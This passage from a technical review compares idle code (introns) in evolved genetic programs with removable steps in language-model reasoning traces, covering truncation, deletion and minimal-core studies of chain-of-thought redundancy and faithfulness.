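The intron share also depends on the problem. Across 16 problems, including these two, it ranged from 37 to 83 per cent under crossover and from 12 to 52 per cent under instruction mutation that always altered the effective code. On every problem, it was lower under this mutation than under crossover. Part of the variation between problems probably comes from the number of registers, which depended on the number of inputs. A figure such as "60 per cent of evolved code is idle" therefore means little without the search settings.

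### Idle code in trees

Tree programs have no structural introns, so tracing data flow finds nothing to remove. Their total size gives only a rough idea of how much idle code they contain. On Brameier's 16 problems, trees bred by crossover had 1.6 to 3.1 times as many operations as the effective code of the corresponding linear programs. Semantic introns may account for some of the extra operations, but a linear program can also store a result and reuse it, while a tree has to recalculate it in each branch that uses it.

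Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, look for the superfluous parts directly. They call the whole tree the genotype, because crossover and mutation change it. Their method extracts the phenotype, which is the part that determines the tree's behaviour.

1. Run the tree on the training data and record the output of every subtree, including single variables and constants.
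2. Compare the outputs of every pair of subtrees. Two subtrees match if the difference between them is zero after rounding to five decimal places.
3. Take the largest subtree that has a smaller match, and put the smallest match in its place.
4. Cross the replaced subtree and everything inside it off the list, and return to step 3 until no matches are left.

For example, in the tree (x + 0 × z) × y, the subtree x + 0 × z always has the same value as x. The method can replace the subtree with x without simplifying 0 × z first. This leaves x × y, which has three nodes instead of seven.

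The method can also use a match from a different branch. If a tree contains both x + x + x and 3 × x, it replaces the longer expression with the shorter one. But x + x + x is not idle, since deleting any of its terms would change the result. The reduction in size therefore includes code that affects the result but could be shorter, like the two lines that each add 1 in Brameier's example.

The method can miss redundant code because it can only use subtrees that the tree already contains. For example, it cannot replace 0.3 + 0.4 with 0.7 unless 0.7 appears elsewhere in the tree. It also compares outputs only on the training data, so it may remove code that matters for other inputs.

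Banzhaf and Bakurov tried the method on five regression datasets of 103 to 1,005 rows, using populations of 100 trees over 100 generations with no limit on tree depth. The exact phenotypes were on average two to three times smaller than the full trees, so half to two thirds of the nodes were superfluous under this test.

They also extracted approximate phenotypes, in which two subtrees match if their outputs are close. The threshold depends on the tree. At 10 per cent, for example, two subtrees match if the difference between them is among the smallest 10 per cent of all differences between subtrees in that tree. These phenotypes were 10 to 20 times smaller than the full trees.

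The approximate trees compute something different from the originals, so it would be wrong to conclude that 90 to 95 per cent of the code was idle. For the best tree of each generation, the coarser settings removed nearly all the progress that evolution had made. In one example, a setting of 2.5 per cent removed nothing more than the exact method had, while settings of 5 per cent and above left a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov describe as of little use. Approximation reduced the average error of the whole population, however, so the damage was concentrated in the trees that had learned the most.

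### Do introns protect working code?

Most changes to effective code make a program worse. When Brameier's mutations always altered the effective code, about 85 per cent of all variations increased the error on problems like the surface one, and about 65 per cent did so on classification problems. A program with many introns has a better chance of producing offspring that work as well as it does, because a random change is more likely to hit an intron. Introns could therefore spread even though they don't improve the program's own score. Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that introns would also make improvements rarer, because fewer changes would hit effective code.

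How well introns protect effective code depends on the size of the changes. Suppose a program has 30 effective instructions and 30 introns, evenly mixed. Deleting one instruction at random hits effective code half of the time. If the program grows to 200 instructions by adding introns, this happens only 15 per cent of the time. But if crossover removes a fifth of the program, the short program loses 12 instructions and the long one loses 40. About six of the lost instructions are effective in both cases, so the extra introns make no difference.

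Brameier's unrestricted crossover resembles the second case because it exchanges longer runs of instructions as programs grow. On the surface problem, 63 per cent of the code was structural introns, but only 22 per cent of variations left the effective code unchanged. Under instruction mutation, the two figures were almost equal, at 42 and 43 per cent.

An intron can also become effective when crossover moves it into another program. The new program's output may depend on the register that the instruction writes to, and the instruction may then overwrite a value that the program needs.

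If introns are a form of protection, more disruptive variation should produce more of them. Brameier tested this by raising the maximum number of simultaneous mutations from one to 20. The intron share rose from 42 to 68 per cent on the surface problem and from 40 to 60 per cent on the spiral problem, which he interprets as a protective reaction. The program lengths support this only in part. The average number of introns rose from 31 to 50 on the surface problem but only from 31 to 35 on the spiral problem, where the share rose mostly because effective code fell from 44 to 23 instructions. Large changes may just make it harder to build up working code.

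### Taking the introns out

A more direct test is to remove introns during the search and see whether the results get worse. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* reports that earlier researchers did this in every generation and found that performance dropped significantly. It suggests the likely reason is that introns protect against crossover.

Brameier ran the same kind of test by removing all structural introns after each variation. He also repeated it with a starting population of programs that were as long as before but contained only effective code. The error is the sum of squared errors for the surface problem and the number of misclassified points for the spiral problem.

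| Crossover runs | Surface: error | Surface: length | Spiral: error | Spiral: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introns kept, ordinary start | 15.4 | 180 | 26.1 | 185 |
| Introns removed, ordinary start | 26.9 | 51 | 26.0 | 162 |
| Introns kept, fully effective start | 13.3 | 178 | 24.3 | 183 |
| Introns removed, fully effective start | 6.1 | 111 | 18.8 | 164 |

With the ordinary start, removing introns did considerable harm on the surface problem but none on the spiral problem. Brameier's main explanation for the harm is that, without introns, each crossover exchanges a larger number of effective instructions. But this would also apply to the fully effective start, where the programs without introns had the lower error on both problems.

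The loss of code at the start of the run better explains the drop in performance after pruning. Ordinary starting programs are short and contain many introns, so removing the introns leaves very little code. As Brameier notes, many programs then become identical, and the population loses much of its diversity. Crossover has trouble restoring that diversity because it can only rearrange instructions the population already has. Such a drop is therefore weak evidence that introns protect anything, unless the experimenter has also made up for the code lost at the start.

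### Introns added on purpose

Another way to test protection is to give programs introns that cannot turn into anything else. Nordin and colleagues introduced these as explicitly defined introns. As Brameier describes their system, a whole number sits between adjacent instructions, and crossover treats it as that many empty instructions. A larger number makes crossover more likely to cut the program at that point.

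Brameier used a simpler version, in which an explicit intron is an empty instruction in the program. Mutation cannot change it, and it stays idle wherever crossover puts it, so it can also be used to check a method for detecting idle code. He kept the number of ordinary instructions in the starting programs at about ten and added different numbers of empty ones.

When he filled the starting programs up to the limit of 200, the error fell from 15.4 to 5.6 on the surface problem and from 26.1 to 18.1 on the spiral problem. The effective code shrank by about half, from 67 to 30 instructions and from 102 to 54. The number of ordinary structural introns fell even more, from 113 to 23 and from 83 to 25, and empty instructions largely replaced them.

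This is weaker evidence for protection than it first appears. The share of variations that left the effective code unchanged rose only from 22 to 25 per cent on the surface problem and from 14 to 16 per cent on the spiral problem, so crossover still changed the effective code most of the time. If the empty instructions protected it, they did so by reducing the number of effective instructions that each crossover changed. Brameier attributes such a reduction to the smaller size of the effective code and to the fact that empty instructions could not become effective after a move.

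Longer starting programs may also explain the improvement. In a separate experiment on the surface problem, with a slightly different set of operations, Brameier started crossover runs with 200 random instructions instead of ten. This alone reduced the error from 15.5 to 6.9. On the spiral problem, however, the longer start increased the error from 25.7 to 36.1. The evidence for explicit introns therefore comes mainly from the spiral problem, where they helped but additional ordinary instructions did not.

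### Can new code develop unseen?

Introns might also help the search. A mutation inside an intron has no effect on the score, so selection does not remove it. Over many generations, these mutations could build up a useful piece of code, which a single later mutation might connect to the output. Introns could also preserve useful code that an earlier mutation had disconnected.

Rothlauf and Sotto (2019), in *On the role of non-effective code in linear genetic programming*, tested whether introns help the search by preserving useful code. On standard regression problems, they either removed the structural introns in every generation or replaced them with random ones. Neither treatment reduced performance. Losing useful code should have reduced it, so they reject this explanation.

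They did find evidence that introns help by making the population more diverse. This fits the experiment with random introns, since random code is diverse too. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that removing introns did no harm, unless removal has an advantage that makes up for the lost diversity, such as smaller programs or a larger share of effective changes.

Brameier varied how often mutations were neutral, meaning that they left the score unchanged. Most neutral mutations in his runs affected only introns, but some altered the effective code. In one set of runs, his system tried up to three mutations, stopping at the first that left the effective code unchanged. In another, it tried up to three, stopping at the first that did not make the score worse. He then combined this second rule with mutations that always altered the effective code.

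Extra attempts take computing time when the system has to score them, so the table gives the error both after 1,000 generations and after a million scored programs.

| Mutation rule | Surface: 1,000 generations | Surface: equal scoring | Spiral: 1,000 generations | Spiral: equal scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.5 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Prefer changes to introns only | 17.6 | 4.5 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
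| Prefer changes that do no harm | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Always alter effective code | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Always alter effective code, prefer changes that do no harm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7.1 |

More changes to introns made the results worse, even with equal scoring. This agrees with Rothlauf and Sotto's finding and counts against the idea that much useful code develops in introns. Brameier concludes that the valuable neutral changes are those that alter the effective code.

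His experiment does not fully establish this. A rule that prefers harmless changes also rejects harmful ones, which would improve the search even if neutral changes had no value of their own. The last two rows also show that, with equal scoring, the rule reduced the error on the surface problem but made almost no difference on the spiral problem.

### Do introns make programs grow?

Genetic programming researchers use the word "bloat" for growth in program size without a matching improvement in performance. According to the protection argument, programs bloat because those with more introns have more surviving offspring. Another explanation does not assume this advantage. Any given behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one, because another intron can always be added. A search that has stopped finding improvements and wanders among equally good programs therefore tends to end up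 with longer ones. Banzhaf and Bakurov trace this argument to work by Langdon and Poli in 1998.

*Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* calculates how quickly the number of longer versions increases. Let n be the number of possible instructions. At a position where i of the γ registers no longer matter, i × n/γ of these instructions are introns. The number of ways to lengthen a program from m₁ to m₂ instructions by adding introns is then at least

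Σ (i × n/γ)^(m₂ − m₁),

where the sum runs over every value of i that can occur, and less than

(m₂ × S)^(m₂ − m₁),

where S is the sum of the numbers i × n/γ themselves.

For example, with 600 possible instructions, six registers and values of i from 1 to 5, these numbers are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. There are then at least 1,500 ways to add one intron (100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500) and at least 550,000 ways to add two (100² + 200² + 300² + 400² + 500²). But this count does not determine how fast programs grow. Brameier's programs averaged about 75 instructions under instruction mutation and more than 180 under crossover, although the same number of longer versions was available to both.

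Structural introns are not the only cause of growth. In Brameier's crossover runs with the ordinary start, removing them reduced the average length on the surface problem from 180 to 51 instructions, but on the spiral problem only from 185 to 162. Removal also raised the effective code there from 102 to 162 instructions, while the error stayed the same. Brameier concludes that semantic introns had replaced the structural ones, which is easier on the spiral problem because its programs can contain conditions. Tree programs also grow without any structural introns. The exact phenotypes that Banzhaf and Bakurov extracted grew after the first generations, though much more slowly than the full trees.

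This substitution also affects the intron shares. If the search produces fewer semantic introns when structural ones are available, counting only structural introns gives a minimum for the amount of idle code, and the uncounted part may be larger in programs that appear to have few introns.

Brameier also reports that programs may not grow at all if the search rejects every neutral change and alters only one instruction at a time. He considers neutral changes almost the only source of introns under instruction mutation. This shows how introns get into a program, but it is consistent with both explanations, because random wandering among equally good programs and protection both require neutral changes. Protection works through offspring that do as well as their parents, so it has no benefit if the search rejects them.

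The role of crossover in program growth is also unsettled. In Brameier's linear programs, crossover greatly increased program size, while mutation had little effect, even when it could replace long runs of instructions. Banzhaf and Bakurov expected the same in trees, but their trees grew larger when mutation made up 80 per cent of the variation than when crossover did. Their mutations replaced whole subtrees, and they suggest that this was more destructive than crossover and that the trees grew larger as protection.

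## How much of a reasoning trace can be cut off or deleted?

The measured share of removable material is as high in reasoning traces as in evolved programs. In some experiments a model could do without 90 per cent of its trace, and deleting a single step almost never changed the answer. But a model can sometimes answer without a trace, and the last lines of a trace usually contain the answer, so steps that seem unnecessary in these tests may still have mattered when the model wrote them.

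### Early tests on short traces

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests that researchers still use to check whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model arrived at its answer. The model tested was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not a reasoning model in today's sense. It wrote a trace because the prompt told it to think step by step, and the traces averaged only four sentences.

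They altered these traces in four ways:

1. Early answering is a truncation test. It cuts the trace after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asks for the answer.
2. In the mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error. The original model then writes the rest of the trace again.
3. In the paraphrase test, a model that cannot see the question rewords the beginning of the trace, and the original model continues from there.
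4. The filler test replaces the whole trace with rows of dots.

The table gives the results of the first two tests on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns show how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over all possible positions of the cut or mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
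|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

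On the last three sets, removing the whole trace changed fewer than 10 per cent of the answers. On AQuA it changed more than 60 per cent. Tests should compare individual answers as well as accuracy, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. On LogiQA, the trace barely improved accuracy, but truncating it often changed the answer, so the trace must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. Brameier's deletion test can also miss such changes when it compares only a program's total error.

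Inserting a mistake into the trace changed more answers than truncating the trace did on all eight sets. One likely reason is that a false statement can lead the model away from an answer it would have given without any trace. Another is that the model writes a new continuation after the mistake, which can end differently by chance.

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, so the traces probably did not carry hidden information in their wording. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning because the final sentences almost always state the answer, and a paraphrase would repeat it. Filler text did not improve accuracy on any of the eight sets, which suggests that this model did not use the extra tokens for computation it left unwritten. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) later replaces the entire trace with a single "...", on the grounds that filler without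 repetition gives more reliable measurements. This version of the test is almost the same as removing the trace.

On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. In a separate experiment with addition problems, the trace had less influence on the answer when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A model that can already add the numbers gains nothing from writing out the steps, so a low rate of change may just reflect high accuracy. A later reply, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), takes its title from this problem.

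### The shortest beginning that gives the right answer

Reasoning models write much longer traces. In the most detailed truncation study of such traces, from May 2026, Zhai and colleagues tested four open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each model wrote three traces for each of 210 problems, 60 from GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and 150 from MATH-500 (competition mathematics at five levels of difficulty). Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 reached the right answer, and the study measured redundancy only in those.

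The procedure for each trace is as follows.

1. Split the trace into N steps, again at blank lines and certain opening words.
2. Keep only the first k steps. Add the marker that ends the model's thinking and the opening words of a final answer.
3. Have the model complete the answer in at most 64 tokens, which leaves little room for further reasoning.
4. Find the smallest k for which this forced answer is right. In traces of more than 30 steps, try only about 30 evenly spaced values of k.

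This smallest k is the length of the critical prefix, written k*. The redundancy ratio is

1 − k*/N.

If a trace has 20 steps and the forced answer first becomes correct after step 4, the ratio is 1 − 4/20, or 80 per cent.

Zhai and colleagues then repeated the test with a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had to find the answer from the same shortened traces.

| Model | Problems | Average steps | Median k* | Redundancy, own reading | Redundancy, outside reader |
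|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 12.0 | 1 | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 23.0 | 1 | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 5.5 | 1 | 67.5% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 16.4 | 1 | 90.6% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 31.0% |

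In six of the eight rows, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. Counting words instead of steps changes the ratios by less than five percentage points. Harder problems needed more of the trace. Depending on the model, the critical prefix averaged 1 to 4.5 steps at the easiest level of MATH-500 and 16 to 32 steps at the hardest, where redundancy was still 46 to 85 per cent.

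Traces varied widely in how many of their steps were necessary. One problem asks for the domain of log x². DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer in the first step, then produced 85 more steps that derived it in other ways and considered which base the logarithm had. In a problem about converting a number to another base, all 45 steps were necessary because each carried out the next part of the calculation.

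The outside reader, GPT-4o mini, usually needed a longer opening portion of the trace than the model that wrote it. The gap is largest for Qwen3, at nearly 60 points. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also be better at solving the rest of the problem internally. GPT-4o mini also had instructions to rely only on the reasoning provided, while the models reading their own traces did not. A step-by-step comparison of the two readers covers only 48 of Qwen3's 314 correct MATH-500 traces, too few to decide between these explanations.

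The study also reports inconsistent ratios for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. The main table has 69.0 per cent. The researchers then repeated the test with four different minimum step lengths, to check that their way of splitting traces did not matter, and got ratios of about 76 per cent, including 76.3 per cent for the setting used in the main study. The check does show that the minimum length makes little difference, but the seven-point gap exceeds the margin of error in the main table, and the study does not explain it.

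### Problems that need no trace

The test starts at k = 1, so it doesn't check whether the model could have answered with no trace. If the model can, the first step will look sufficient even if it only restates the question. The trace then gets the highest possible ratio, 1 − 1/N, which is 80 per cent for five steps and 98 per cent for fifty. Lanham and colleagues had already included the empty trace in 2023.

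Redundancy under this formula also rises with trace length. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-7B needed an average of 1.5 steps and DeepSeek-R1 needed 2.7, but R1-Distill-7B has the lower redundancy because its traces are less than half as long.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer before the first sentence of the trace and after every later one. On mathematics problems with short numeric answers, Qwen3-30B gave the same answer at every point in 31 per cent of traces, which means it gave its final answer before it had written any reasoning. The share was 18 to 21 per cent for the three smaller Qwen3 models and 8 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. On multiple-choice questions it was at least half for every model, though with four options some of this agreement is luck.

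These figures suggest that the missing baseline inflates the redundancy ratio on mathematics problems, but that most of these problems need some reasoning. Without any trace, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 60 percentage points on the numeric problems and by 15 points on multiple-choice questions.

Zhai and colleagues found that different traces for the same problem have similar redundancy, and they take this as a sign that the ratio isn't just noise. But we would also expect similar redundancy if the model can answer some problems without a trace, because every trace for such a problem has a critical prefix of one step.

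Leaving out wrong answers also affects the results. DeepSeek-R1 solved about 93 per cent of the MATH-500 attempts with fairly short traces, but only 44 per cent of those with traces in the longest tenth. The average therefore omits many of the traces in which the model had the most difficulty, and a ratio for "the hardest problems" covers only the hard problems it solved.

### The first right answer may not last

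The critical prefix ends where the forced answer is first right, even if the next step makes it wrong again. Suppose a model is only guessing, and each forced answer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being right. The first right answer then takes five attempts on average. With a test after every step, a 50-step trace would appear to be 90 per cent redundant, although the model never settled on the answer before the end. With 30 evenly spaced tests, the figure would be about 84 per cent.

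Real guesses are not independent because the same model reads almost the same text each time, which makes a lucky success less likely. But in experiments by Datta and colleagues, the forced answer to a numeric problem changed often, 7 to 14 times per trace on average, depending on the model.

They therefore count the tokens after the forced answer changes for the last time. On numeric problems, these make up 25 to 51 per cent of the tokens. The figure for Qwen3-30B is 50.5 per cent, whereas Zhai and colleagues report 91 per cent redundancy for the related model in their study. The two studies differ in other ways, including which problems they use and how they treat wrong answers, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

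The 50.5 per cent also seems to leave out traces in which the answer never switched. In one task, where a model only has to choose a software tool, 99 per cent of traces contained no switch, but the reported share of tokens after the last switch is 24 per cent. If traces without a switch counted as entirely idle, that share would be close to 100 per cent. The same change would raise the figure for Qwen3-30B on numeric problems from about half to roughly two thirds. Much of that increase would come from problems for which the model needed no trace.

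Datta and colleagues also calculate a smoothed version that ignores brief changes of answer, which raises the share for Qwen3-30B from 50.5 to 70.2 per cent. Smoothing may better show when the model settled on an answer, but it is a poor guide to where to cut the trace, because a cut during one of the brief changes would produce a different answer.

Zhai and colleagues' own results include some evidence that early answers do not always last. In a separate test on 120 traces per model, the first half of a trace produced the right answer only 75 to 85 per cent of the time, although the critical prefixes suggest that QwQ-32B and Qwen3 had nearly always produced a right answer well before that point. But it is unclear whether the models themselves or the outside reader gave the answers in this test. If the reader did, the lower success rate might only reflect its greater difficulty with short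 beginnings.

### Deleting one step at a time

Zhai and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test with forced answers. They call a step critical if the answer becomes wrong without it.

| Model | MATH-500: critical steps | MATH-500: share | GSM8K: critical steps | GSM8K: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 of 743 | 8.3% | 0 of 698 | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 3 of 2,604 | 0.1% | 38 of 1,240 | 3.0% |
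| R1-Distill-7B | 7 of 1,416 | 0.5% | 11 of 248 | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8 of 3,744 | 0.2% | 76 of 856 | 8.9% |
| All models | 80 of 8,507 | 0.9% | 125 of 3,042 | 4.1% |

The totals combine very different results across models and datasets. DeepSeek-R1 accounts for 62 of the 80 critical steps on MATH-500 but none on GSM8K. The other three models have smaller shares of critical steps on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the longer traces on MATH-500, in which each step contributes less. That cannot explain DeepSeek-R1's opposite pattern. Its 743 steps correspond to only about 35 traces of average length, so a few unusual traces may be responsible.

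A bigger problem is that the deletion usually leaves the answer in the trace. When the researchers kept only the last 5 per cent of each trace, that was enough for the right answer in every QwQ-32B trace and at least 96 per cent of the DeepSeek-R1 traces. For QwQ-32B, this meant three to five steps out of about 55. The test measures only direct effects, so nearly all steps would appear removable even if the model had needed all of them to work out the answer. The prompt also contained a note that one step was missing, which may have encouraged the model to fill the gap.

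The result also doesn't mean that one could delete 99 per cent of the steps together. Several steps often support the same answer, so deleting one may change little while the others remain. Removing every step caused the 60-point loss for Qwen3-4B.

### Stopping a model early

Even if most of a trace is idle, stopping the model early to save computing time can make it much less accurate. Zhai and colleagues tested a simple rule that stops the model as soon as two consecutive steps end with the same number. On 450 DeepSeek-R1 traces from MATH-500, the rule shortened the traces by 68 per cent, from 1,369 to 432 words on average, but accuracy fell from 72.5 to 32.5 per cent. The model often repeats an intermediate result before it does the final calculation, which triggers the rule before the model reaches its answer.

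A reduction of 68 per cent almost exactly matches the redundancy in the main table for DeepSeek-R1 on these problems. But that ratio describes what could have been cut in hindsight, because finding the critical prefix requires comparing every forced answer with the correct one, which nobody has while the model is still working.

More elaborate rules do better. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the forced answer already matches the final one. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On numeric problems with Qwen3-4B, stopping when the probe was confident saved 41 per cent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. A less cautious setting saved 68 per cent and lowered accuracy by 29 points. Some of this loss comes from the probe's errors, so the results show how many tokens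 this method can save, not how much of the trace is idle.

A much simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports almost no loss of accuracy after cutting off the last quarter of each trace. When only the first quarter remained, nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Some answers that had been wrong became right, which means that the later steps in those traces had a harmful effect.

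Long traces can also reduce accuracy by running into a length limit. *APR* (2026), a study of redundancy in mathematical reasoning, found that 23 per cent of traces in which the model never finished its thinking already contained the right answer.

### Does training make traces long?

Zhai and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for long traces. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right. In the theoretical model, solving a problem takes K successful steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the reasoner may stop at any time. The researchers claim to prove that under this reward, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal.

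The proof wrongly assumes that the number of attempts does not depend on how many have succeeded, which rules out stopping once the problem is solved. A reasoner that keeps trying until it has K successes will solve the problem with probability 1 and needs only K/p attempts on average, which is six for K = 3 and p = 1/2.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. If the reward doesn't depend on length, idle steps don't lower it, so training doesn't directly penalize them. Introns in evolved programs likewise escape direct penalty when selection depends only on a program's error. Checking an answer again may also help a reasoner that can't determine whether the answer is right. This could explain why so much of the text after the critical prefix consists of checks, and those checks would then have a use.

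### Results on other models

Other truncation tests from 2026 also show that the answer often stops changing before the trace ends, but how early depends on the model and the question. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its forced answer, excluding problems that the model could solve without a trace. This sentence came after 13 to 23 per cent of the tokens in Google's gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of problems.

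With gpt-oss-20b, Scalena and colleagues also tested whether the text after this sentence could still influence the answer. They kept the whole trace but changed some of the numbers in the later part by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of these numbers, 95 per cent of the answers stayed the same. When they changed half, only 72 per cent did, even though cutting off the later part entirely had not changed any answers. Text that can be cut off without changing the answer can therefore still mislead the model if someone alters it, perhaps because the altered numbers include the stated answer. Scalena and colleagues also warn against calling this text useless because it may, for example, help the model in a later turn of the conversation, which would not show up in a test of the immediate answer.

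In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that how much of a trace could be cut depended heavily on the type of question. They used two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, forced answers were highly accurate from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers began near chance and improved gradually as the trace went on. Using a probe to decide when to stop saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU but only 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy to the full traces. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its output. On MMLU, a probe could generally read the final answer earlier in the trace for larger models, which fits the effect of size that Lanham and colleagues found in 2023.

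Difficulty does not always reduce the idle share, however. Datta and colleagues tried three harder sets of questions. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, only 16 per cent of the tokens came after the last switch. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, 50 per cent did, but the model answered just 5 per cent of these questions correctly. On such questions, a long idle ending may only mean that the model settled on a wrong answer early.

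All of these tests on reasoning models used open-weight systems: DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its output, QwQ, Qwen3, gpt-oss and Gemma 4. A truncation test requires the complete trace and a way to make the model answer from a shortened copy, and anyone who runs an open-weight model has both. Companies can run the same test on their own closed models, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2023, but outsiders cannot if the company provides only a summary of the trace or does not let users supply a shortened one. The results differ so much between open-weight models that there is little basis for applying any of these percentages to a closed one.

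The tests also don't cover models that work on a task over many turns. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026) points out that earlier experiments altered the reasoning within a single turn, whereas a model that repeatedly calls outside tools accumulates reasoning across turns. A step that didn't affect the answer in one turn could still affect what the model does several turns later.

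## What is the smallest set of steps that still gives the answer?

Deleting almost any single step of a long trace leaves the answer unchanged, but the model may not be able to do without all of those steps at once. Finding out how much of the trace it needs requires deleting several steps together and checking whether the rest still leads to the answer.

Suppose a model has to calculate 12 × 7 + 9 × 8, and its trace contains three steps:

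1. 12 times 7 is 84.
2. 9 times 8 is 72.
3. So we need 84 plus 72.

Suppose also that the model can answer only if both products appear somewhere in the text. Deleting any one step then changes nothing, so all three steps are idle under a leave-one-out test. But the model still needs either step 3 or both steps 1 and 2. Each of these two sets is a core, meaning a set of steps that is enough to give the answer but no longer enough if any step is removed.

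Testing every subset of steps would find the smallest one that still gives the answer, but a trace of 60 steps has more than a billion billion subsets. Researchers therefore use a greedy search, which deletes one step at a time and keeps a deletion only if the trace still gives the answer. Even if the search tries every remaining step before each deletion, 60 steps require at most 1,830 trials (60 + 59 + … + 1). Like delta debugging, the search stops when no single step can be deleted without losing the answer, so a smaller set may still exist.

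### Preparing the traces

Nikankin and colleagues ran the most detailed search of this kind in April 2026. They used gpt-oss-20b, three R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The problems came from MATH-500 and from HARP, a larger set of mathematics problems with six levels of difficulty. Each model wrote one trace per problem, always choosing the most probable next token.

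Before looking for cores, the researchers narrowed down the material in four steps.

1. They discarded every problem that the model could solve without a trace. To stay in, a problem had to produce a wrong answer in at least four of five attempts.
2. They discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer.
3. They removed shortcut steps, which either lead to the right answer on their own or state it outright. If the remaining steps no longer sufficed, they discarded the trace.
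4. They cut each trace at the earliest point where it sufficed. The part before the cut is the sufficient prefix.

The truncation and leave-one-out tests by Zhai and colleagues included problems that can be solved without a trace and did not remove the stated answer. The first and third steps correct these two weaknesses.

The third step also discarded many traces. On HARP, only about a third of the R1-Distill models' correct traces passed, compared with 43 per cent for Olmo and 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. In the rest, the model could no longer answer reliably without the shortcut steps, possibly because the rule also removes genuine calculations, such as "84 plus 72 is 156", that are enough by themselves to produce the answer. For most of these models, the results therefore describe a minority of correct traces.

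The sufficient prefix averaged 34 to 64 per cent of the trace, depending on the model and the problems. It was 54 per cent for R1-Distill-7B on MATH-500. The redundancy ratio that Zhai and colleagues report for the same model implies about 39 per cent. The studies split traces differently, but some of the gap probably comes from problems that need no trace.

### Sufficient and attainable

A shortened trace T has to meet two conditions. The first is sufficiency. The model completes an answer five times from the question and the shortened trace, and

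Sufficiency(T) = number of correct answers / 5.

The second condition, attainability, uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose between four equally likely ones. If PPL is the perplexity of a text that directly follows the question, then

Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)] / [PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full trace)].

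The full trace scores 1 and the bare answer scores 0. In a hypothetical example, the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5 and the bare answer has a perplexity of 21.5. A shortened trace with a perplexity of 3.5 then scores 1 − (3.5 − 1.5)/(21.5 − 1.5) = 0.9, and one with a perplexity of 7.5 scores 0.7. Nikankin and colleagues require a score of at least 0.8 on both measures.

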